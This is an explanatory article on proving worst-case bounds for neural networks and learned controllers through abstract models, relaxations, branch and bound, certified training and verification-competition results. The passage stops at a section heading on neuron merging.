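# Guaranteed worst-case bounds from abstract models of learned systems

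## What an abstract model is and what a guarantee from one says

A worst-case bound is a proved limit on how badly a system can behave, valid for every input or starting point in a stated set. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs and circuits, has produced such bounds for decades. They are harder to prove for learned systems, such as neural networks or agents trained by trial and error, because the behaviour of these systems is learned from data and stored in many numbers that nobody can read line by line like a program. One response is to replace the learned system with a much smaller abstract model, in which a single state represents many states of the original, and to prove the bound for that model.

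Abstract models are useful because testing covers so few of the possible cases. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a bug exists but never that none does, and that a convincing argument for correctness has to use the mechanism's internal structure.

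Learned controllers also cannot be tested on every possible input. In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) estimated how long it would take to sample a heating and cooling controller on a coarse grid, with twenty values for each continuous input. Each decision took half a second to compute, so one sample per grid cell would take about 444 hours, and the values between samples would remain untested.

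### A heating controller in one-degree bins

Suppose a small neural network runs the heater in one room (the numbers here are invented). Every 15 minutes, it reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. Between readings, the room warms by 0.5 °C if the heater is on and cools by 0.5 °C if it is off. The network has learned to heat below 19.3 °C, but it wrongly leaves the heater off below 18.2 °C, a range its training data hardly covered. The room starts somewhere from 19 °C up to just under 21 °C, and it must never fall below 18 °C.

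The concrete system is the network and its room, and its states are exact temperatures, of which there are infinitely many. The abstraction map h sends each temperature to its whole-degree bin, so h(19.37) = 19. The abstract model has one state per bin, and arrows show which bins can follow which. The cautious rule is to draw an arrow whenever at least one temperature in the first bin leads to a temperature in the second. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) use this rule, which they call existential abstraction, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. For the heater, it gives the following arrows.

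| Bin | What the heater does | Temperature at the next reading | Next bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | off | 19.5 to 20.5 | 19, 20 |
| 19 | on below 19.3, otherwise off | 18.8 to 19.8 | 18, 19 |
| 18 | off below 18.2, otherwise on | 17.5 to 17.7, or 18.7 to 19.5 | 17, 18, 19 |

A model with these arrows is an over-approximation, which means it allows everything the room can do and possibly more. This one does allow more, because bin 20 has an arrow back to itself. The abstract room can therefore stay in that bin forever, whereas the real room cools out of it within two readings.

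### The matching-steps argument

The extra behaviour comes from the conditions that let a proof about the abstract model carry over to the concrete system. Every concrete starting state must map to an abstract starting state. Whenever the concrete system can step from s to t, the abstract model must have an arrow from h(s) to h(t). If t breaks the requirement, h(t) must count as bad.

If s₀, s₁, …, sₙ is any path of the concrete system, then h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(sₙ) is a path in the abstract model, because each concrete step has its matching arrow. If sₙ were bad, the abstract model would contain a path from a start state to a bad state. The abstract model is small enough to search completely, and if the search finds no such path, the concrete system has none either.

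Computer scientists say that the abstract model simulates the concrete one. *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner, 1971) gave an early definition of this relation. Clarke and colleagues prove a more general theorem, which covers a large class of requirements about all the paths of a system, provided that no abstract state mixes concrete states that satisfy a condition named in the requirement with states that do not. The 18 °C limit meets this proviso because it is the edge of a bin. Had the limit been 18.4 °C, bin 18 would contain both good and bad temperatures, and a careful modeller would have to treat the whole bin as bad.

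The theorem holds in only one direction, because the abstract model can contain a violation that the concrete system cannot produce. Such a violation is called a spurious counterexample. The table contains one, the path 19, 18, 17, which ends in a violation but which the room cannot follow. Temperatures that step down from bin 19 into bin 18 land between 18.8 and 19 °C, where the heater is on, so the room then warms to between 19.3 and 19.5 °C and never reaches bin 17. The path exists in the abstract model because bin 18 merges the temperatures the room visits with the faulty range below 18.2 °C, which it never visits.

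Refinement fixes this, here by splitting bin 18 at, say, 18.5 °C. Every temperature in the upper half leads to bin 19, and from bin 19 the room can go only to bin 19 or the upper half. No abstract path from the start now reaches the lower half or bin 17, so the matching-steps argument guarantees that the room never falls below 18.5 °C. The true minimum is 18.8 °C, which a room at 19.3 °C reaches one reading later. This bound is tight, meaning close to the true value. A proof that the room stays above absolute zero would be equally correct but vacuous, because it adds nothing to what we already knew.

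### The refinement loop

Clarke and colleagues automated this routine for hardware designs and programs with finitely many states. Their algorithm builds a first abstraction by grouping values that satisfy the same conditions in the program text, then searches the abstract model for a violation. If it finds none, the matching-steps argument shows that the concrete system has none either. If it finds one, the algorithm replays the abstract path in the concrete system. It takes all the concrete starting states in the first group, computes where they can go, keeps those that land in the second group, and continues along the path. If any states remain at the end, the violation is real. If none remain at some step, the violation is spurious, and the algorithm splits the group where the replay got stuck and starts again.

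The cut must separate the states that real runs reach from the offending states, which have a step onward but are never reached. In one example from Clarke and colleagues, twelve states form four groups of three, and the replay gets stuck in the group {7, 8, 9}. Real runs reach state 9, but it has no step to the last group. State 7 has such a step, but no run reaches it. State 8 has neither property, so it is free to go on either side of the cut. In the heated room, the reached states are those from 18.8 to 19 °C, the offending ones lie below 18.2 °C, and those in between are free. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new groups is NP-hard in general, so they use a heuristic that groups the free states with the offending ones. For the heater, this heuristic would cut at 18.8 °C and give the exact minimum.

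The loop always ends for systems with finitely many states, because each split makes a group smaller and no group can have fewer than one state. But an interval of temperatures can be halved indefinitely, so continuous systems need either a separate argument that the loop ends or a time limit.

Their main industrial case was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which two existing tools had failed to verify. The new program abstracted 144 variables, refined three times and found a previously unknown bug. Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks. For example, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses counterexamples to guide the splitting.

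The size of abstract models remains a problem. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) models a building with two rooms, each with its own radiator. With 21 bins for each room temperature and 9 for each radiator, the abstract model already has 21 × 21 × 9 × 9 = 35,721 regions. Abate (2025) writes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that current algorithms produce either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly.

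### Proving presence and proving absence

A violation found in an over-approximation may not occur in the concrete system, so someone has to replay it there to confirm it. Proving that a failure exists requires an under-approximation, a model that keeps only behaviours the concrete system has, though perhaps not all of them. The simplest example is an ordinary test run. If the room starts at 19.3 °C and is at 18.8 °C a quarter of an hour later, that run refutes the claim that the room never drops below 19 °C. Even a thousand runs that stay above 19 °C would not prove that the next one will. With bins, a modeller can build an under-approximation by drawing an arrow from one bin to another only where every temperature in the first leads into the second.

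Peter O'Hearn turned this into a logic for proving that programs have bugs. *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) compares it with the older logic for proving that they have none. In the older logic, the set of results written down must contain every result the program can reach, whereas in O'Hearn's the program must be able to reach every result in the set. A proof of correctness can therefore approximate the details along each path as long as it covers all the paths, while a proof that a bug exists can ignore most paths but must keep the details of those it follows.

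### Soundness and completeness

The general theory behind over-approximation is older than the refinement loop. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, showed that many apparently unrelated program analyses were instances of one method. The analyser runs the program on descriptions of sets of values, such as "between 2 and 5", instead of the values themselves, and each description must include every value the real program could produce.

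A method of this kind is sound if the bounds it proves always hold for the concrete system as the modeller described it. It is complete if, given enough refinement or computation, it settles every question it is built for. Cousot (2008) explains in the overview *Abstract Interpretation* that questions about what programs do are undecidable in general, so any automatic tool must sometimes run forever, miss errors or raise false alarms. Cousot also warns that a check can be sound for the model but unsound for the system. For instance, most proofs about networks assume exact real arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers.

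Neural networks of fixed size are easier to analyze than programs in general. A standard network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, usually adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The matching-steps argument also applies to networks, with each layer as a step and the neurons' values as the state.

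*Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Tsao, 2024) works through an example of checking whether a two-input network's output always stays at 0.5 or above. It does, since the lowest output is 0.64. Tracking each neuron's range separately proves a lower bound of only 0.44, which is too low to settle the question. An abstraction that also records how the neurons depend on one another proves a bound of 0.544, which is high enough. Both methods are sound but incomplete. Complete methods exist for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the network.

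The term "false positive" can confuse readers who move between fields. Cousot uses it for an alarm raised when there is no fault, which incomplete tools produce. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, uses it for a certificate for a property that does not hold, which only an unsound tool would issue.

In practice, researchers put far more weight on soundness. The field's annual contest gives each tool a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A correct verdict of "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150. The organisers' report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

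### Four kinds of bound

Quite different quantities go by the name of guarantee, and an abstract model that supports one of them may be useless for another.

One kind of worst case is the worst output over a set of inputs, the maximum of f(x) over all x in a set X. An and colleagues impose two such conditions on their controller: when a room is too warm, the temperature setting must be below the current temperature, and when it is too cold, above it. Both conditions must hold for every input. The invented heater would fail a similar test because it stays off at every temperature below 18.2 °C, even though its room never gets that cold. The claim about the room is also a worst case over inputs, but the function is the whole run, with the starting temperature as input and the lowest temperature reached as output.

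Models that include chance are usually Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward or cost for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An and colleagues describe heating control as an MDP in which the state is the room temperature, the action is a pair of temperature settings, and the reward falls as energy use and discomfort rise. They treat weather and occupancy as outside disturbances.

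To turn the invented room into an MDP, suppose each quarter-hour carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that someone opens a window and the temperature drops below 18 °C. A day has 96 quarter-hours, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^96, or about 9%. An upper bound on the probability of failure limits this number for every allowed starting state. The work on the two-room building instead guarantees a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target temperature in time while avoiding extremes.

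A bound on expected cost limits an average over chance outcomes, taken for the worst starting state and sometimes the worst policy. If a day has about a 9% chance of a failure that costs 100 euros, and otherwise costs nothing, the expected cost is about 9 euros a day, but the worst day costs 100 euros. Some ways of merging states preserve this average exactly but do not necessarily preserve the cost of the worst day.

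Average accuracy, which ordinary test scores estimate, is the share of correct answers on inputs drawn from some distribution. A system with high average accuracy can still fail every time on some inputs if those inputs are rare. A temperature log from days with the windows closed contains nothing below 18.8 °C, so the heater responds correctly to every reading in it. If an open window then cools the room to 18.1 °C, the heater stays off and the room keeps cooling.

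## Bounding a network's outputs by passing sets through its layers

A verifier can bound a network's outputs for a set of inputs by applying abstract interpretation layer by layer. It starts from a simple description of the inputs, such as a range for each one, and computes a new description at every layer. The lowest and highest values in the last description are valid bounds on the output.

This works as long as no layer drops a value. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) writes the condition as

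T(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T#(a)).

Here a is a description, and γ(a) is the set of points that fit it. T applies the real layer to every point in a set, and T# is the verifier's version of T, which turns one description into another. If every layer meets the condition, the matching-steps argument applies to the whole network.

Most properties that researchers check this way concern robustness. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "cat". It is robust at radius ε if the label stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 is one step in an 8-bit image. The network gives every class a score and picks the highest, so the verifier subtracts every other class's score from the score for "cat" and tries to prove that each difference stays above zero for all allowed changes.

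### Intervals

The simplest way to describe a set is to give a range for each neuron. An affine layer computes y = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. If the inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so it turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

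The trouble starts when a later neuron combines earlier ones. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x in [−1, 1], the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so y lies in [0, 1]. Interval propagation finds that each ReLU lies in [0, 1] and adds the two ranges, which gives [0, 2]. An output of 2 would need x to be 1 and −1 at once, but interval propagation doesn't rule this out because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and doesn't record that both depend on the same x.

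The error can grow quickly with depth, even without ReLUs. Suppose a layer turns two inputs into their sum and their difference, and the next layer does the same again. The outputs are twice the original inputs, so their true ranges are twice as wide as the input ranges, but the computed intervals are four times as wide. Each such pair of layers therefore doubles the error, and after ten pairs the computed intervals are 2^10 = 1,024 times too wide.

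Splitting the input fixes the problem in the small example, as splitting a bin did in the heater example. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is always 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so the sum lies in [0, 1]. The other half gives the same range by symmetry, so the combined bound is exact. One input needs only one cut, but a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2^3072 pieces. For larger inputs like these, it helps to use descriptions that keep some of the dependence between neurons.

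### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared variables, each of which can vary between −1 and 1:

z = v + Me.

The list v holds the constants, e holds the shared variables and the matrix M holds the multiples. Neurons that contain the same shared variable vary together. An affine layer turns v into Wv + b and M into WM. This step is exact, so the ten pairs of layers that made the intervals too loose cause no error here.

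A ReLU has a kink, which a zonotope cannot reproduce. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) separates stable neurons from the rest. A neuron is stable if its input range [l, u] does not cross zero, in which case the ReLU either copies its input or outputs 0, and the verifier can do the same. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The verifier then encloses the kinked line between two parallel lines by replacing ReLU(z) with

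λz + μ + μe′, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

The new shared variable e′ stands for the error.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4. ReLU(x) becomes x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4, and ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4. When the network adds them, the x terms cancel, leaving 1/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/4, which lies in the exact range [0, 1]. The zonotope bounds ReLU(x) alone less tightly than the interval does, since it allows values down to −1/2, but it bounds the sum more tightly because it keeps track of how both terms depend on x. Memory use grows with each unstable neuron, which adds a column to M.

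### Linear bounds

A relaxation is a larger, simpler set that replaces the exact set of values a neuron or layer can take. Most relaxations are convex, meaning that they contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, because computers can find the highest and lowest points of such sets efficiently. For an unstable ReLU with output y, the smallest convex choice is a triangle with the sides

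y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) draw the triangle relaxation for x between −1 and 1, where the upper side is y ≤ (x + 1)/2. In the running example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, so their sum is at most 1. Neither can be negative, so the sum is at least 0. The triangle relaxation therefore gives the exact range [0, 1].

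Using all three sides means solving an optimisation problem for each bound, which is slow for large networks. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) keep the upper side but replace the two lower ones with a single line y ≥ αx, where α is any number from 0 to 1. To find a lower bound on the output, the verifier works backwards, starting with the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line, and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons plus a constant, and the verifier repeats the step until it has an expression w·x + c in the inputs x. If the inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, the lowest value of this expression is w·m + c − |w|·r.

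Every α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. DeepPoly picks the slope that leaves less area between the lines. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, give the two areas as (u² + u|l|)/2 for α = 0 and (l² + u|l|)/2 for α = 1, so the rule chooses 0 when |l| is larger than u and 1 when it is smaller. In the running example the two areas are equal, and choosing each neuron's slope separately can loosen the final bound. If both neurons get the same slope, the lower lines add up to αx − αx = 0, which is exact. If ReLU(x) gets slope 1 and ReLU(−x) gets slope 0, they add up to x, and the lower bound drops to −1. A later version called α-CROWN therefore adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the final bound. The search can stop at any time because every set of slopes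 it tries gives a sound bound.

### Why exact bounds are hard

We can see why checking ReLU networks is NP-complete by encoding 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, in a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network can add the outputs of such neurons to count the failed clauses.

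The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, which don't represent true or false. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between, so a second output that sums this expression over all the inputs is zero only when every input is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input makes both outputs zero could also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

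The annual contest tests the tools on networks of this kind because the organisers know the right answers in advance. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 of these problems in 2026. The formulas were random and had at most 100 variables, so this result does not contradict the theory, which concerns the worst case.

### The convex barrier

Relaxations require less computation because they allow inexact bounds, and for some functions they cannot give exact ones. Mao and colleagues build on a 2024 theorem by Maximilian Baader and others about max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two numbers, for inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation cannot bound this function exactly, whichever ReLU network computes it. The same is true of every other relaxation that treats neurons one at a time, because the triangle is the tightest of them.

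The maximum of x₁ and x₂ is usually written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the expression is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this bound is 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂. A relaxation that also uses x₂ itself can add the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which holds because both inputs are at most 1. The upper bound is then exactly 1.

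Relaxations that link several neurons in this way are called multi-neuron relaxations. They are more precise, and one might hope that a powerful enough version would always be exact. Mao and colleagues prove that it would not. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a hidden layer with the values

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, making each absolute value out of two ReLUs.

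When u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The pairs (u₁, u₂) that the network can produce therefore fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus line segments along the axes out to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The output is at least 1 for all of these pairs. But a convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. Even the best convex description of the hidden layer includes this pair, which no input produces, so the lower bound it gives cannot exceed 0.

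The later layers cannot remove the pair (1, 1), because a layerwise relaxation only has constraints between neighbouring layers, and this pair has a valid continuation through the rest of the network. It is a spurious state, like the path to bin 17 in the heater example. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

Treating several consecutive layers together does not help in general either. The proof inserts layers that copy their inputs between the two halves of the network, until the halves are too far apart for any one constraint to span both halves. The proof holds even if the relaxation treats 99% of the layers at once. Only a relaxation that covers the whole network is always exact, and computing it amounts to solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues extend the result to other common neuron functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, and have checked all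 their proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

These theorems prove that bad networks exist, not that trained networks resemble them. One of the same paper's two positive results is that for every ReLU network and every convex set of inputs with flat sides, there is a network that computes the same function on that set and that the best layerwise relaxation bounds exactly. The proof appends a few layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, which removes spurious outputs without changing real ones. This isn't a usable algorithm, because it requires knowing that minimum and maximum beforehand, but it shows that the obstacle to exact bounds is how a network is written. Single-neuron relaxations are more limited, because no rewriting of max(x₁, x₂) makes them exact.

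The other result is that if the input set is divided into convex pieces that stay convex as they pass through each layer, the best layerwise relaxation is exact on each piece, and the worst value over all the pieces is the exact bound. Such a division always exists for a ReLU network, because the network is linear on any piece where no neuron switches on or off.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns that observation into an algorithm. The verifier quickly computes a bound for the whole input set. If the bound is not good enough, it picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. The neuron is now stable in both, so its relaxation error disappears, and the bounds on later neurons usually tighten too. The verifier drops a subproblem as soon as its bound meets the requirement and splits the rest again.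 If a subproblem has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear on it and an exact answer is easy to compute, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

The drawback is that a network with k unstable neurons can need 2^k pieces, or about 10^15 when k is 50. Mao and colleagues prove that the best layerwise multi-neuron relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case than a single-neuron one, and they give an example in which it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. But each piece takes longer to bound with the multi-neuron relaxation, so the total time may not be shorter.

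The contest gives a rough idea of how much branching adds. α,β-CROWN, the winner in both 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties to the winner's 1,982. Some of that gap has other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and solved nothing on several benchmarks. Where both tools worked, the difference varied widely. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN 127, though the benchmark's designers had already removed the images that plain CROWN could handle.

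The way a network is written also affects how much computation verification takes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed a benchmark in which some networks have been rewritten to make stable neurons unstable without changing the outputs. The two best tools still settled all 120 problems, but PyRAT, which came third overall, settled 94. Merging neurons reduces the computation by giving the verifier a smaller network.

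Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that memory is also a limit, because standard implementations must hold all the weights and all the coefficients of the relaxation on one graphics processor. They adapt two methods for training large models so that several processors can share the memory load.

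### Training networks to have provable bounds

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training replaces the usual loss, which measures how wrong the network is on each training image, with one that measures how wrong it could be anywhere in a box around the image. Interval propagation gives a range for each class score over the box. The training procedure takes the lowest score for the right class and the highest score for every other class, then adjusts the weights to improve this worst combination. The interval formulas contain only matrix products and ReLUs, so the usual gradient methods apply.

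Interval bounds are loose, so this procedure penalises networks for failures that cannot happen, which lowers their accuracy. MTL-IBP reduces this effect by mixing the interval loss, which overestimates the worst-case loss, with the loss at the worst point an attack can find, which underestimates it.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP for the 2026 contest. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photos, the standard-width network for radius 2/255 labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were both correct and robust. For radius 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary training achieves well above 90% accuracy on the same photos, but without comparable guarantees. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the network for the smaller radius of 1/255 labelled 41.2% of images correctly, and 27.8% were provably robust.

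Certified accuracy counts only the proofs that finish, so it depends on the verifier as well as the network. The wider network for radius 2/255 classified 85.4% of images correctly, but only 60.3% were certified, compared with 66.0% for the narrower network. The verifier hit its 1,000-second limit on 14.3% of checks for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If all of those images were robust, the true robust accuracies would be 74.6% and 72.6%, so it is unclear which network is more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time, using almost 35 days of computing without an answer. The networks trained for 8/255 timed out in only 1.3% of cases, so the heavier training made verification easier, but it lowered accuracy by at least 26 points.

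### What the tools can prove

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended benchmarks with less support. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

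The July 2026 edition had 13 tools from 11 teams, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
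|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | safe advice for avoiding aircraft collisions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | reworded sentences keep their class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | image keeps its label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | image keeps its label | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | image keeps its label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | image keeps its label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
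| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | image keeps its label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The original checks of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs, took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. On other benchmarks that don't involve images, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties of networks that do jobs inside computer systems, such as locating records in a database, and settled 68 of 69 problems about networks that predict how to run a power grid.

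The overall figure of 94% depends on which benchmarks are counted and how hard their problems are. safeNLP alone supplies almost a third of the problems, and without it the share falls to 91%. Some designers removed easy cases beforehand, which lowers the share, while others chose very small disturbances, which raises it. In a benchmark on indoor cameras, where α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. On the hard cases that Kaulen picked from his certified networks, the winner settled 38 of 60. Tools also often solve a problem by finding a counterexample, which shows that the network fails. On the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and no tool proved a single image robust.

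A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16, the largest network, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it and left more than a third of the transformer problems unsolved. This is partly because some of the VGGNet16 problems involve changing only a single pixel, and partly because of the structure of transformers.

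### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain a step called attention, which computes how much each word or image patch influences the others. Attention multiplies one list of numbers, the queries, by another, the keys. Both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers, whereas an affine layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights.

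If a query q lies in [q_L, q_U] and a key k lies in [k_L, k_U], then (q − q_L)(k − k_U) cannot be positive. Multiplying out gives a linear upper bound:

qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U.

Swapping the roles of the two ranges gives a second upper bound. When q and k both lie in [0, 1], the two bounds are qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. Taking the smaller of the two gives a tighter bound, but it has a kink, and carrying both through every layer would make the number of bounds grow exponentially. An earlier method by Zhouxing Shi and others uses the same fixed choice throughout.

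Liu and colleagues noticed that the smaller of two bounds A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B). Applying the slope α from CROWN to this ReLU gives the weighted average (1 − α)A + αB as a bound. Their tool adjusts the weights by gradient descent until it proves the property or runs out of time. They tested it on ten models with up to six layers, each trained to judge whether a review is positive, and let one word's vector vary within a radius. With six layers, they could prove the property for a radius up to 3.6 times that of the earlier method. With one layer there was little or no gain, and the new method did worse in one of the 1,400 tasks. Huang, Wei and colleagues also use adjustable bounds in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) and find that the advantage grows with depth.

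Attention then applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) found the exact worst case for a weighted sum of these shares when each score has its own range. The sum is largest when the scores with large weights are at the top of their ranges and the others are at the bottom. After sorting the scores by weight, the verifier only has to find the cut-off between the two groups, which means trying about as many combinations as there are scores. No sound method can give a tighter bound from the ranges alone. It would also have to use how the scores depend on one another, which is the same kind of information that intervals lost in the example with |x|.

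On the contest's vision transformers, the ACT tool reported proofs for all 200 problems, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result may not be reliable, because it gave ten wrong verdicts elsewhere. This benchmark is also unlikely to expose a false proof, since its designers removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. The models are weak by current standards and label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The designers reduced them to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

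Language models are even harder to bound. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use zonotopes to bound how far single layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, can differ from simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them. They state that verifiers cannot yet handle the full model, so they start again at each layer from a convex set around values observed there. Their bounds hold for that set but are not carried through from the model's input.

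*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to certify all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It certifies that the most likely next word stays the same for 40% of 50 sample texts at a radius of 0.002. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the texts, but some of those certificates were false. Tests found no false certificates with a factor of 2, which is good evidence, but not proof, that there are none.

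All of these results cover small neighbourhoods of particular texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why a guarantee for every text is much harder to get. A verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every text in the set, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words), so there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens.

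## Shrinking a network by merging its neurons

The methods in the previous section simplify the sets of values that pass through the network but leave the network unchanged. Another option is to merge neurons and run an ordinary verifier on the smaller network. Verification time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so even a modest reduction may help.

A merged network rarely computes exactly the same function as the original. If the requirement is an upper limit on the output y, the merged network's output must be at least as high as the original's on every allowed input, so that proving the limit for the merged network also proves it for the original. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, gave a merging rule with this property. Requirements that involve several outputs can be put in the same form by adding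 a few neurons that combine those outputs into one.

### Sorting the neurons

Raising a neuron's value may raise the output through one connection and lower it through another. The method therefore splits each hidden neuron into copies before merging any neurons. Each copy keeps all the incoming weights, so it has the same value as the original, but it keeps only some of the outgoing weights.

Each copy's outgoing weights are either all positive or all negative, and increasing its value either raises or lowers the network's output. The method determines this direction by working backwards from the output. A positive weight keeps the direction of the neuron it leads to, and a negative weight reverses it.

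Splitting leaves the network's function unchanged but can make it up to four times as large. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, grow from 300 hidden neurons to as many as 1,200. In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) sort neurons only by their effect on the output, which is enough for soundness and at most doubles the network's size.

### The merging rule and the 7x example

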